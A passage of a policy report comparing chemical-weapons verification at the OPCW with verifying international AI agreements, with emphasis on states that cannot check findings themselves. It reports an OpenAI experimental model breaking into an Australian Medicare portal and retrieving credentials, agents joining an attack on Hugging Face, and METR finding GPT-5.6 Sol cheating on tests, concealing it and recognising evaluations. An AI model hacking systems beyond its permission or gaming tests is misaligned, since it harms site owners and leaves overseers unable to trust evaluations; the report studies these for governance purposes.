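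Members divided along similar lines over an incident that governments could judge without a laboratory. In April 2018, Dutch intelligence officers expelled Russian agents who were preparing to hack into the OPCW's networks. McLeish found that the states that expressed concern at the Council's October meeting were mainly Western, while others did not mention the incident in their published statements.

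Most abstaining states belong to neither bloc, so alliances explain their votes less well. The Trench warned in 2021 that countries in the Global South might become reluctant to support either side if OPCW disputes came to look like a conflict between West and East. Consistent with that warning, abstentions rose from 34 to 45 at the next vote, and 41 of the 45 were by African or Asian states.

Regional solidarity with Syria may account for some of the Arab votes. Syria's neighbours Iraq, Jordan and Lebanon abstained in both 2021 and 2023. Bahrain and Morocco supported the suspension in 2021 but abstained in 2023, a few months after the Arab League readmitted Syria. But Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar voted against Syria every time, and Arab solidarity cannot explain why Ghana, Uruguay and the Philippines also moved to abstention.

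The content of the 2023 decision may have mattered as well. A government might agree to take away Syria's vote in The Hague but be less willing to restrict its own companies' exports without a decision by the UN Security Council.

The roll calls cannot show whether trade or aid influenced governments. To test that, researchers would have to compare similar countries with different economic ties to Russia and Western donors, and account for region and existing alliances. The Trench tracked how each state's votes changed between 2018 and 2021, but says its figures do not explain why.

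### Objections to the OPCW's mandate

Some governments objected to the OPCW naming perpetrators at all. Russia argued in 2018 that attribution belonged to the Security Council. Iran, which has a laboratory, complained of the attribution team's "illegal mandate" when explaining its 2021 vote (Iran, 2021).

Changes in votes between 2018 and 2021 suggest that the mandate mattered to a minority of states. Eight countries that had opposed the attribution power, including India, South Africa, Uganda and Viet Nam, abstained on the suspension, as one would expect if they disliked the procedure but did not want to defend Syria. That cannot explain the votes of Malawi, Mexico, Nigeria, Oman, Tunisia and the United Arab Emirates, which had voted to create the power but abstained when the Conference used its results to punish Syria.

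Budget votes are another test of whether these states objected to the team's mandate. According to The Trench, the OPCW's budget includes money for the team, and McLeish reports that opponents of the 2018 decision had objected to the related spending. A government that considered the team illegal therefore had a reason not to support the budget. Yet 20 of the 33 states without laboratories that abstained in April 2021 had voted for the budget the previous December. Of the 43 that abstained on Syria in November 2023, 27 had voted for the budget the day before. These votes are imperfect evidence because the budget also pays for ordinary inspections, training and salaries, which many of these states wanted. But they suggest that most of the abstainers did not object to the mandate strongly enough to withhold money from the OPCW.

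Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, Guatemala, Panama and Uruguay abstained in 2018 on giving the OPCW the power to attribute chemical attacks, then voted in 2021 to suspend some of Syria's rights in the organisation. None of the six had a designated laboratory in March 2021. Between the two votes, the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team published its reports on Ltamenah and Saraqib. These states may have found the reports convincing. If so, their votes are the best evidence in the voting record that findings can persuade governments that cannot check them. But they may also have preferred a diplomatic penalty to a new investigative power, or responded to lobbying by France and its partners.

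### What a vote cannot reveal

In 2018, governments voted on whether the Secretariat could name perpetrators, almost two years before the new team named any. In 2021 and 2023, they voted on penalties and other measures. No roll call was on whether they believed a finding. A government could fully believe the Ltamenah report and abstain because it opposed sanctions, or doubt the report and vote in favour to please an ally.

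Governments also know that others can see how they vote. In a roll call, each delegate answers aloud, and the OPCW later publishes the names. In November 2023, by contrast, the Conference elected three Eastern European members of the Executive Council by secret ballot. Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine won, and Russia, the only other candidate, lost. The secret ballot made it safer to vote against Russia, but states could have had many reasons unrelated to Syria for denying it a Council seat.

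The votes of states that could check the chemistry are also hard to interpret. Russia's laboratories are among the best in the OPCW's tests, and Russia voted against all three decisions. France apparently had no laboratory that could receive OPCW samples in March 2021, but it led the campaign to suspend Syria the following month. These votes don't show what either country's chemists thought of the sarin evidence.

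Abstention is even more ambiguous. It might mean that officials read the report and found it weak, that they accepted it but wanted consensus, or that nobody in the capital studied it before the delegate had to vote. Internal advice to the delegates would distinguish between these explanations, as would records of which governments asked to read the classified annex on the Ltamenah sarin.

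## What governments without frontier AI developers can check today

A treaty entitles the OPCW's members to read the findings they argue over, but no treaty gives governments a similar right to findings about artificial intelligence. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are mostly American or Chinese. Other governments know only what the developers publish about these models, what a few better-placed governments share, and what they can observe themselves.

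### What an agreement would require governments to know

Governments that agreed to limit advanced AI would need to know who is training very capable models, what those models can do, and whether developers are keeping to the limits. Researchers have proposed international verification bodies for this purpose, but none exists.

Developers train a model by running calculations on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the number of these calculations, or operations, is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. Under the European Union's AI Act (2024), a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ operations. The developer counts the operations itself. Other governments can spot a large data centre by its size and electricity use, but they cannot tell what its chips are calculating.

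Testers find out what a model can do by running evaluations, which are structured tests such as asking the model to break into a practice computer network. The results depend heavily on which version of the model the testers receive. The public version usually refuses dangerous requests, so testers with access only to that version may underestimate what the model could do without its safeguards.

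Most of the evidence that a developer is keeping to a limit is inside the company, in its training records and the logs of what its AI agents have done. Agents are models that can take actions, such as browsing websites or running programs, as well as answer questions.

| Question | Main evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is training a very capable model? | Chip use, electricity use, training records | The developer and its data centre; outsiders can see the buildings |
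| What can the model do? | Evaluations, preferably without safeguards | The developer and any testers it admits |
| Is the developer keeping to the limits? | Training records and agents' logs | The developer |

### No binding agreement

No binding international agreement requires states to provide this information. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit model training or provide for inspectors.

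On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An external auditor could be a check on a company, but the reported terms do not entitle other governments to see the auditor's findings.

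The United States and China have made more progress on talking about AI than on agreeing rules for it. At a summit in Washington in late September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry also announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what each side would tell the other.

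The US-China channel on AI was still being set up on 10 November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke about it in New York. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Shared testing methods would be useful, but neither government would learn from them what a particular model in the other country can do.

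Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, they pledged more cooperation on AI, but they announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how it would verify this in the other's armed forces. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

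The channel also depends on what companies tell their own governments. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for notifying each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Even if the channel works, it will connect only two governments, so a third country whose website an American agent had entered would have no right to a warning through it.

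### Who can test a frontier model

A developer's own staff can test its models most thoroughly, because they can study unreleased versions, switch off the safeguards and read the logs. But they work for a company that wants to sell the models. Other evaluators are more independent but have less access, and usually need the developer's permission.

| Evaluator | How it gets access | Main limitation |
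|---|---|---|
| Developers' own teams | Complete access | Commercial interest in the result |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary arrangements with developers | Developers can refuse |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Voluntary agreements with developers | Developers can refuse |
| EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | Legal powers under the AI Act | Covers models on the EU market |
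| METR, a non-profit organisation in California | Developers' permission, or public versions | No power to demand anything |

The British and American AI institutes have tested some models before release, including new models from Anthropic and OpenAI that they evaluated jointly in late 2024. A developer in either country can still decline to have its models tested.

Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware and staff can run and test it. In 2025 CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without needing the company's consent, because their weights are public. For a government with competent engineers, public weights are the nearest thing in AI to a duplicate sample, but they don't help it check a model whose weights the developer has not published.

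METR mainly measures how long and difficult a task AI agents can complete by themselves. In August 2026 it published an investigation of a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models took part. METR could presumably study the agents' messages and reasoning only because OpenAI let it see the records. A foreign government reading the investigation had to trust METR's judgement and trust that OpenAI had supplied everything relevant.

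The EU's AI Office is the only one of these bodies that can compel a developer to cooperate. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, appoint independent experts, and evaluate a model through its ordinary interface or by inspecting its source code. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The Office must consult a board of representatives from all 27 member states before evaluating a model, so Malta or Latvia has at least some say in what it examines.

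But the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. An accident during internal training could therefore fall outside the EU's powers, even if it affected a website in Europe.

### The international network and its joint tests

Government institutes work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. Its ten members then were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only member from Africa, and none were from Latin America.

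A country can belong to the network without being able to test frontier models alone. Kenya's government laboratory has struggled in the OPCW's chemical tests, and the institutes in the network's exercises also have very different resources. So far, the exercises have mainly aimed to work out how to test models reliably across countries and languages.

In the first exercise, a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American model with public weights. They examined its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it invented facts when answering questions about a given text. The institutes used the pilot mainly to compare their methods.

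The second exercise, which Singapore led in February 2025, tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. The participants wrote or translated more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi, Malay and Telugu, and gave them to two models with public weights. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Human reviewers and another AI model judged whether each answer was safe.

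The results varied by language and type of harm, according to the network's paper, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The AI judge was also less reliable in some languages than in others, so a country that relied on automated marking could get a misleading score in its own language. A small institute can contribute language skills that a richer one lacks. Kenyan reviewers, for example, can recognise a dangerous or absurd answer in Kiswahili that a team in London might miss.

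The third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. Nine members took part, including Kenya but not the United States. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* says the exercise focused on problems with testing methods rather than on the models' capabilities, because agent testing was so new. The exercise is therefore weak evidence about the risk from any particular model.

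In an OPCW proficiency test, each laboratory is graded on whether it finds a known answer hidden in the samples. None of the three exercises graded institutes this way, so the published results do not show which institutes would have noticed a dangerous capability. A government choosing which foreign institute to trust has no equivalent of the OPCW's table of grades.

### What other governments receive

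Governments without an institute can read the International AI Safety Report, which reviews published research and is led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, and about 100 experts contributed to each. An advisory panel of government nominees includes members from Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, Chile and Mexico, so the report has involved more African and Latin American countries than the testing network has.

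The report helps officials judge other people's claims. The 2026 edition, for instance, warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes a reassuring test result less reliable. But its contributors do not test models for the report or inspect companies, so it is unlikely to contain anything developers have not published.

The United Nations has a separate panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The members serve as individuals, and no more than two can have the same nationality. Their task is to assess existing research on the non-military uses and effects of AI and to produce a yearly summary that informs policy without prescribing it. The first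 summary was due at a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026.

The UN panel gives every member state a scientific assessment that neither the United States nor China controls. The General Assembly gave the panel no right to enter a data centre, test an unreleased model or obtain a developer's logs, so the panel has less access than CAISI or METR can get by agreement with developers.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund on AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. In February 2026 he said he hoped to raise $3 billion for it through voluntary contributions. Engineers trained with this money could test models with public weights, but the fund would not get them access to models whose weights are not public.

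### The Medicare portal

Australia is much better equipped than most countries without a frontier AI developer. It belongs to the testing network, opened an AI Safety Institute in early 2026, and has a capable signals intelligence agency. It is therefore a useful example of what a well-resourced government can find out when a foreign company's model causes an incident on its territory.

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model, for internal use only, that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. It asked the model about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model had difficulty finding the answer. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it first tried and failed to access non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to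 a statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

OpenAI later told the agency that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described the incident as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

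Most of the following dates come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to Parliament on 23 November 2026.

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, between about 4 and 5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public |
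| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability, informs the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline |
| 17 September | The agency briefs the responsible minister's advisers |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach |

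Other accounts date the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in California. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August. On those dates, OpenAI took 54 days to notice what its model had done and another 30 to tell Australia. The company said it spent those 30 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

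The company had at least one chance to raise the matter in person. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news article reposted by Head Topics.

#### What Australia could establish itself

Once the email arrived, Services Australia could check part of it. Its penetration testers, who attack systems with permission to find weaknesses, confirmed that the vulnerability existed. Its security staff reviewed the server's logs for anything the model had done beyond what OpenAI had described. The agency knew from its own records that the portal did not store individual patients' records, so it did not need OpenAI to tell it that.

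But the government already had the logs in June, and nobody noticed the intrusion. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach, he said investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect it. Without OpenAI's email, Australia might never have known to investigate.

The government could not see the rest of the evidence. The agent's instructions, reasoning and record of attempted actions were on OpenAI's computers, as were the records of any other agents that had tried something similar. OpenAI found the Australian cases by searching what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs. A government could not repeat that work, and would have had to take the company's word that the search was complete.

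OpenAI's account of the breach also changed. In an email on 10 September, the company said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or similar keys). An official briefing for ministers on 18 September repeated that there was no evidence of this. Ten days later OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reported that the company now said the model had retrieved "internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics" from Services Australia.

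The first statement may have been an honest mistake, or the two may have used the word differently. Either way, ministers relied for at least part of September on a description that the company later contradicted. The agency was checking its logs during that time, but the published messages do not show whether it had found the credentials itself.

In another case, OpenAI said its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and that it was unclear how much of the information was meant to be accessible. Only Victorian officials could say what their access rules were. OpenAI also listed activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, where it said attempts to bypass controls had failed, and at a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales.

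Australia's own AI specialists played no part in the first nine days. On 19 September someone in the minister's office asked Services Australia whether it had involved the AI Safety Institute. The agency's security chief replied that it had not, because his team had concentrated on verifying and fixing the problem. That was a reasonable priority, since the hole in the server had to be closed first, but the institute's staff were most likely to know which of the agent's records to request from OpenAI.

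#### Trusting a negative result

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025, so Australia could not yet assume the list of affected websites was final.

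Dave Orr of Anthropic told the same hearing that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no evidence of similar breaches of Australian government websites (The News International's *OpenAI admits 'not good enough' response to Australia government hacks*). This testimony is useful, and a false answer to a parliamentary inquiry would be risky for the company. But Australia could test the claim only by searching its own servers for intrusions, which it had already failed to notice once. The claim is also harder to verify than OpenAI's admission, because the agency could look for the hole that OpenAI described.

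#### What Australia plans to change

Several government bodies, including the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, carried out a rapid review. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish the review's findings, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how critical the review was of Services Australia, which missed the breach.

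Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies, but the text only recommends that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". This creates no new duty and sets no starting date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, with a regulator that could evaluate models independently and impose penalties, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that they currently decide whether to notify anyone.

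A legal deadline would help shorten delays like the 30 days OpenAI spent investigating before it sent the email. The company can report faster, as it did about a week before the October hearing, when it told the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours. But a deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident would not shorten the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. To shorten that delay, Australia would have to detect such intrusions itself or make developers monitor their agents as they work. OpenAI says it now monitors its agents this way, and that its current systems would have alerted staff to the June breach.

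## How far the chemical weapons experience carries over to AI agreements

After the Medicare breach, Australia could test only part of what OpenAI told it. An international agreement could give governments in that position more evidence, and researchers have proposed several ways to check compliance, some based on the OPCW. They have mostly asked how rivals such as the United States and China could check each other, and have written much less about governments that have no developers, few evaluators and no way to monitor foreign data centres.

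### Proposals based on arms control

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the OPCW with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the START nuclear treaties, the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports, and the Biological Weapons Convention. It concludes that an AI agreement would need strong verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff until defectors revealed it.

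They also found that international bodies tend to give more power to states with advanced technology. The IAEA reserves 13 of its board's 35 seats for such states, much as the OPCW reserves Council seats for states with large chemical industries. They suggest that an AI agreement could do the same for the leading AI nations while representing the rest of the world. A state without AI developers might then be unable to check a finding and also have less say in the response.

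The paper covers the OPCW's inspections and Syria's suspension, but not designated laboratories or members that cannot check a finding. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, does not discuss them either. His main lesson from Syria is that a great power can block enforcement. One of the paper's other lessons would be useful to dependent states. The OPCW attracts members partly by supporting peaceful chemistry, and an AI agreement could attract them by training evaluators.

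Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, propose a new agency that would borrow directly from the OPCW. They analysed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for bilateral treaties. Their agency would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and inspect data centres when something looked wrong. They want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically because governments have historically not demanded challenge inspections of states that a great power protects.

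An automatic trigger would help small states most, since none of them would have to make the accusation. But the three researchers expect governments to keep using their own satellites and signals intelligence, which most small states lack. They do not explain how a member without them would check the agency's conclusions.

They deliberately leave aside whether such a treaty is politically achievable, and the record is discouraging. AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, one of two from the 2010s, expired in February 2026.

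Other proposals begin with the two leading AI powers. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a 2026 paper, proposes a UN agency. The plan would start with talks between the United States and China, and the agency would open by 2028. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft agreement for a coalition led by the two countries. The agreement would limit the computing power used in training and track AI chips. Smaller members of either body would presumably have to accept much of what the United States and China had already settled.

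AI middle powers have not filled the gap with their own laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that none of the 20 provides for independent pre-release testing backed by an international body that could audit and certify compliance. Most of the bodies in charge of AI in these jurisdictions are older regulators that have taken on the subject, and only nine are dedicated to it.

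### Checking a model without seeing it

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. The "Prover" is the state that must show it is complying, and the "Verifier" checks. This is difficult because the Prover wants to keep its models and data secret.

Their solution begins in the Prover's data centre, where trusted hardware or software produces a *cryptographic commitment* for each model and dataset, a short string that does not reveal the data but would no longer match if anyone changed them. It does for a model roughly what a seal does for a grenade. The two states also build a neutral data centre, perhaps in a third country, that both have inspected. The Prover later sends the encrypted model there, and the commitment proves that it is the same one. The Verifier's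 tests run there, and only the results leave the building.

Harack and colleagues think that a few years of serious work could make rules for data centres verifiable, but no publicly known method yet makes such a facility secure enough. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six largely separate ways of checking compliance: security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Much of the hardware does not exist yet, but Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections of data centres can often take its place until it does.

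These designs give dependent states a limited role. Harack and colleagues suggest that a third country could host the neutral data centre or assess compliance on others' behalf, or that states could send groups of experts to review one another. They also advise governments to build their own expertise and write their own tests, keeping some secret. That advice is sensible for Britain or Japan, but a government with no evaluators would have no tests to run in the neutral data centre. Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an international institution should oversee verification, and Baker and colleagues say they examine methods, not which organisations should use them.

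Reviews by other states have a precedent in the Financial Action Task Force, whose members assess one another's anti-money-laundering rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the comparison is imperfect, because financial regulators can work through banks, while a developer that owns its chips may not need any intermediary.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

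| | Chemical weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the material | Two laboratories receive portions, and the inspected state can keep duplicates | The developer decides, unless the weights are public |
| Condition of the material | Decays and runs out | Can be copied exactly, but the developer may change the version |
| Competence of the testers | Graded tests with known answers | No recognised tests or accreditation |
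| Effect of testing | A sample cannot react | A model may recognise an evaluation |
| Standard for the result | Comparison with a reference chemical | Scoring rules still in dispute |
| Pace of change | Procedures from 1997 largely still apply | New capabilities every 6 to 24 months |

AI's only advantage in this comparison is that models can be copied. A soil sample may be too small to share, but any number of evaluators could test exactly the same model without using it up. The barriers to this are secrecy and ownership rather than physical limits. A government negotiating an AI agreement could therefore ask for something like the OPCW's duplicate samples, provided the tests ran somewhere the developer trusted.

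Investigators of the chlorine and CS attacks had to establish how someone had used an ordinary chemical. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore draw too sharp a contrast when they argue that AI is harder to inspect because sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

The larger difference is that chemists could at least agree on how to identify chlorine's products or the tear gas CS. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. But researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet produce evidence that all their colleagues would accept.

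Models may also respond to the test itself. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it saw the model reason about the evaluation environment. METR found it mildly reassuring that the model's bad behaviour, including cheating and concealment, was obvious enough for OpenAI to catch. It said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Negative laboratory results can also mislead, but chemicals do not learn to evade more sensitive instruments.

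The pace of change in AI would make the OPCW's designation system difficult to copy. A strong new laboratory takes 15 months to qualify, and an AI evaluator that took as long could pass with tests designed for models that developers had already replaced.

Recruitment would be harder too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years' service and already loses experienced people as a result.

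### Three scores for one model

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how unsettled scoring rules can change a finding. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

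GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. METR defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or breaking a task's rules. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
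| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose an agreement required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, a normal working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the limit by METR's standard method, which gives 11.3 hours, and above it by the other two. Its rank among models would also depend on the method. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both from Anthropic.

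None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as success exaggerates the model's ability to do long tasks, because a model can find an answer key without being able to write the program. Counting it as failure may underestimate a model that could have done the work honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The cheating also matters in itself, since a model that finds exploits in a test may find them in a government website.

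METR had a standard rule before it started, but the model cheated so often that the rule stopped giving a reliable answer, and METR said it did not consider any of the three numbers robust. Writing rules in advance would therefore not have been enough. An agreement would also need a procedure for this situation, such as repeating the test with the bugs fixed or treating the result as inconclusive.

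METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had given it. A foreign government relying on METR's judgement was therefore also relying on OpenAI's figures.

OpenAI set the terms of access. It gave METR the final model, the model's unedited reasoning, and a "railfree" version that presumably lacked the usual safeguards. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says it changed no conclusions in response to their review. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

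METR served outside readers better by publishing all three estimates than the OPCW did by leaving the laboratories' disagreement out of its conclusions on Mariivka. A government that received only the standard figure would not have known how fragile it was.

### Protections that dependent states could ask for

Governments of countries without AI developers would have the most leverage before an agreement was signed, while the leading powers still wanted their signatures. The chemical weapons cases suggest six protections for these governments, each of which would have drawbacks.

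**Access to raw results.** Members could have the right to read the full record of an evaluation, including failed attempts and how evaluators scored them. Someone would have to pay for secure reading rooms and for staff to remove dangerous details. Developers would object that the records could reveal trade secrets or let rivals train their models to pass the tests. Baker and colleagues suggest releasing very little information, perhaps only "pass" or "fail", to prevent such leaks.

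Reporting only whether a model passed would protect developers at the expense of states that depend on others' evaluations. A bare "pass" would have hidden the notable findings about GPT-5.6 Sol. The OPCW's classified annex on the Ltamenah sarin, which all members may read under confidentiality rules, offers a workable compromise. Evaluators could keep test questions secret while they are in use and release them after replacing them.

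The OPCW must send samples to at least two designated laboratories, but they need not come from countries that distrust each other. An AI agreement could require two evaluators from different blocs. Testing would then cost about twice as much, and each release might have to wait for the slower evaluator.

An American developer would probably refuse to give its model to a Chinese institute. But the evaluators do not have to come from the United States or China, since a European institute and an Indian one could also provide some independence. They also would not need to hold the model's weights if the tests ran in a neutral data centre. Britain's AI Security Institute has already piloted confidential tests with Anthropic, using security features in existing chips.

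The agreement would also need a rule for conflicting results. Always using the higher estimate would cause more false alarms, but it would prevent a single lenient evaluator from clearing a dangerous model.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that AI evaluators take graded proficiency tests, as forensic laboratories do. Organisers could hide some of the tests in routine work, so that evaluators would not know which cases were tests. An international standard exists for running such schemes, but there are no criteria for certifying AI evaluators and no institutions to certify them.

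An organiser could test AI evaluators by training a model with a hidden ability and seeing which of them found it, and could include models without the ability to catch false positives. This would be expensive, because the organiser would have to keep making new models as the technology changed. A developer might reasonably object that finding a planted ability does not prove an evaluator could find one that was not planted. The OPCW's tests have a similar weakness, but they still expose poor laboratories. Dependent states have no comparable test results to use when choosing an AI evaluator.

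Countries that cannot each afford an institute to evaluate AI could share a regional one. Ten engineers paid at the bottom of frontier developers' pay range would cost $5 million a year, or a little under $100,000 for each of the OPCW's 52 African members if they split it equally. Computing would cost extra, but a regional institute could probably hire good people for less than developers pay.

A regional institute would report test results and leave each government to decide how to vote, so it could work even if its members disagreed politically, as African states did when they split three ways over Syria. A greater danger is that the institute might join international exercises without much influence over them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) offers a way to look for this by recording whether each institute in the international network's three joint exercises had authority over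 the design and whether it ran the models itself. A regional institute should insist on both.

**A separate body for attribution.** Finding out what a model did is different from deciding who was responsible. Baker and colleagues point out that investigators might have to decide whether a cloud provider or its customer was at fault, or whether a government had backed a company's violation. They suggest requiring providers and governments to report violations, so that failing to report could indicate complicity. However, OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare breach, so a failure to report may only mean that the violation went unnoticed.

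A separate body to attribute violations would need its own investigators and access to companies' logs, and powerful states would probably call it political. Governments could avoid part of the argument that Russia still makes about the OPCW's attribution team by writing the power to attribute violations into an AI agreement from the start. That power should not depend on renewal by the UN Security Council, where a single veto could end it. A powerful state could still reject an attribution, but keeping this body separate from the technical one would make it harder to dismiss the technical findings for the same reason.

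**Assured funding.** Late dues left the OPCW about a quarter short of its budget in 2026. An AI agency could ask members to pay a year in advance, or it could build up a reserve worth a quarter of its annual budget, which would have covered the OPCW's shortfall. Either would burden poorer members, so their share would have to be small.

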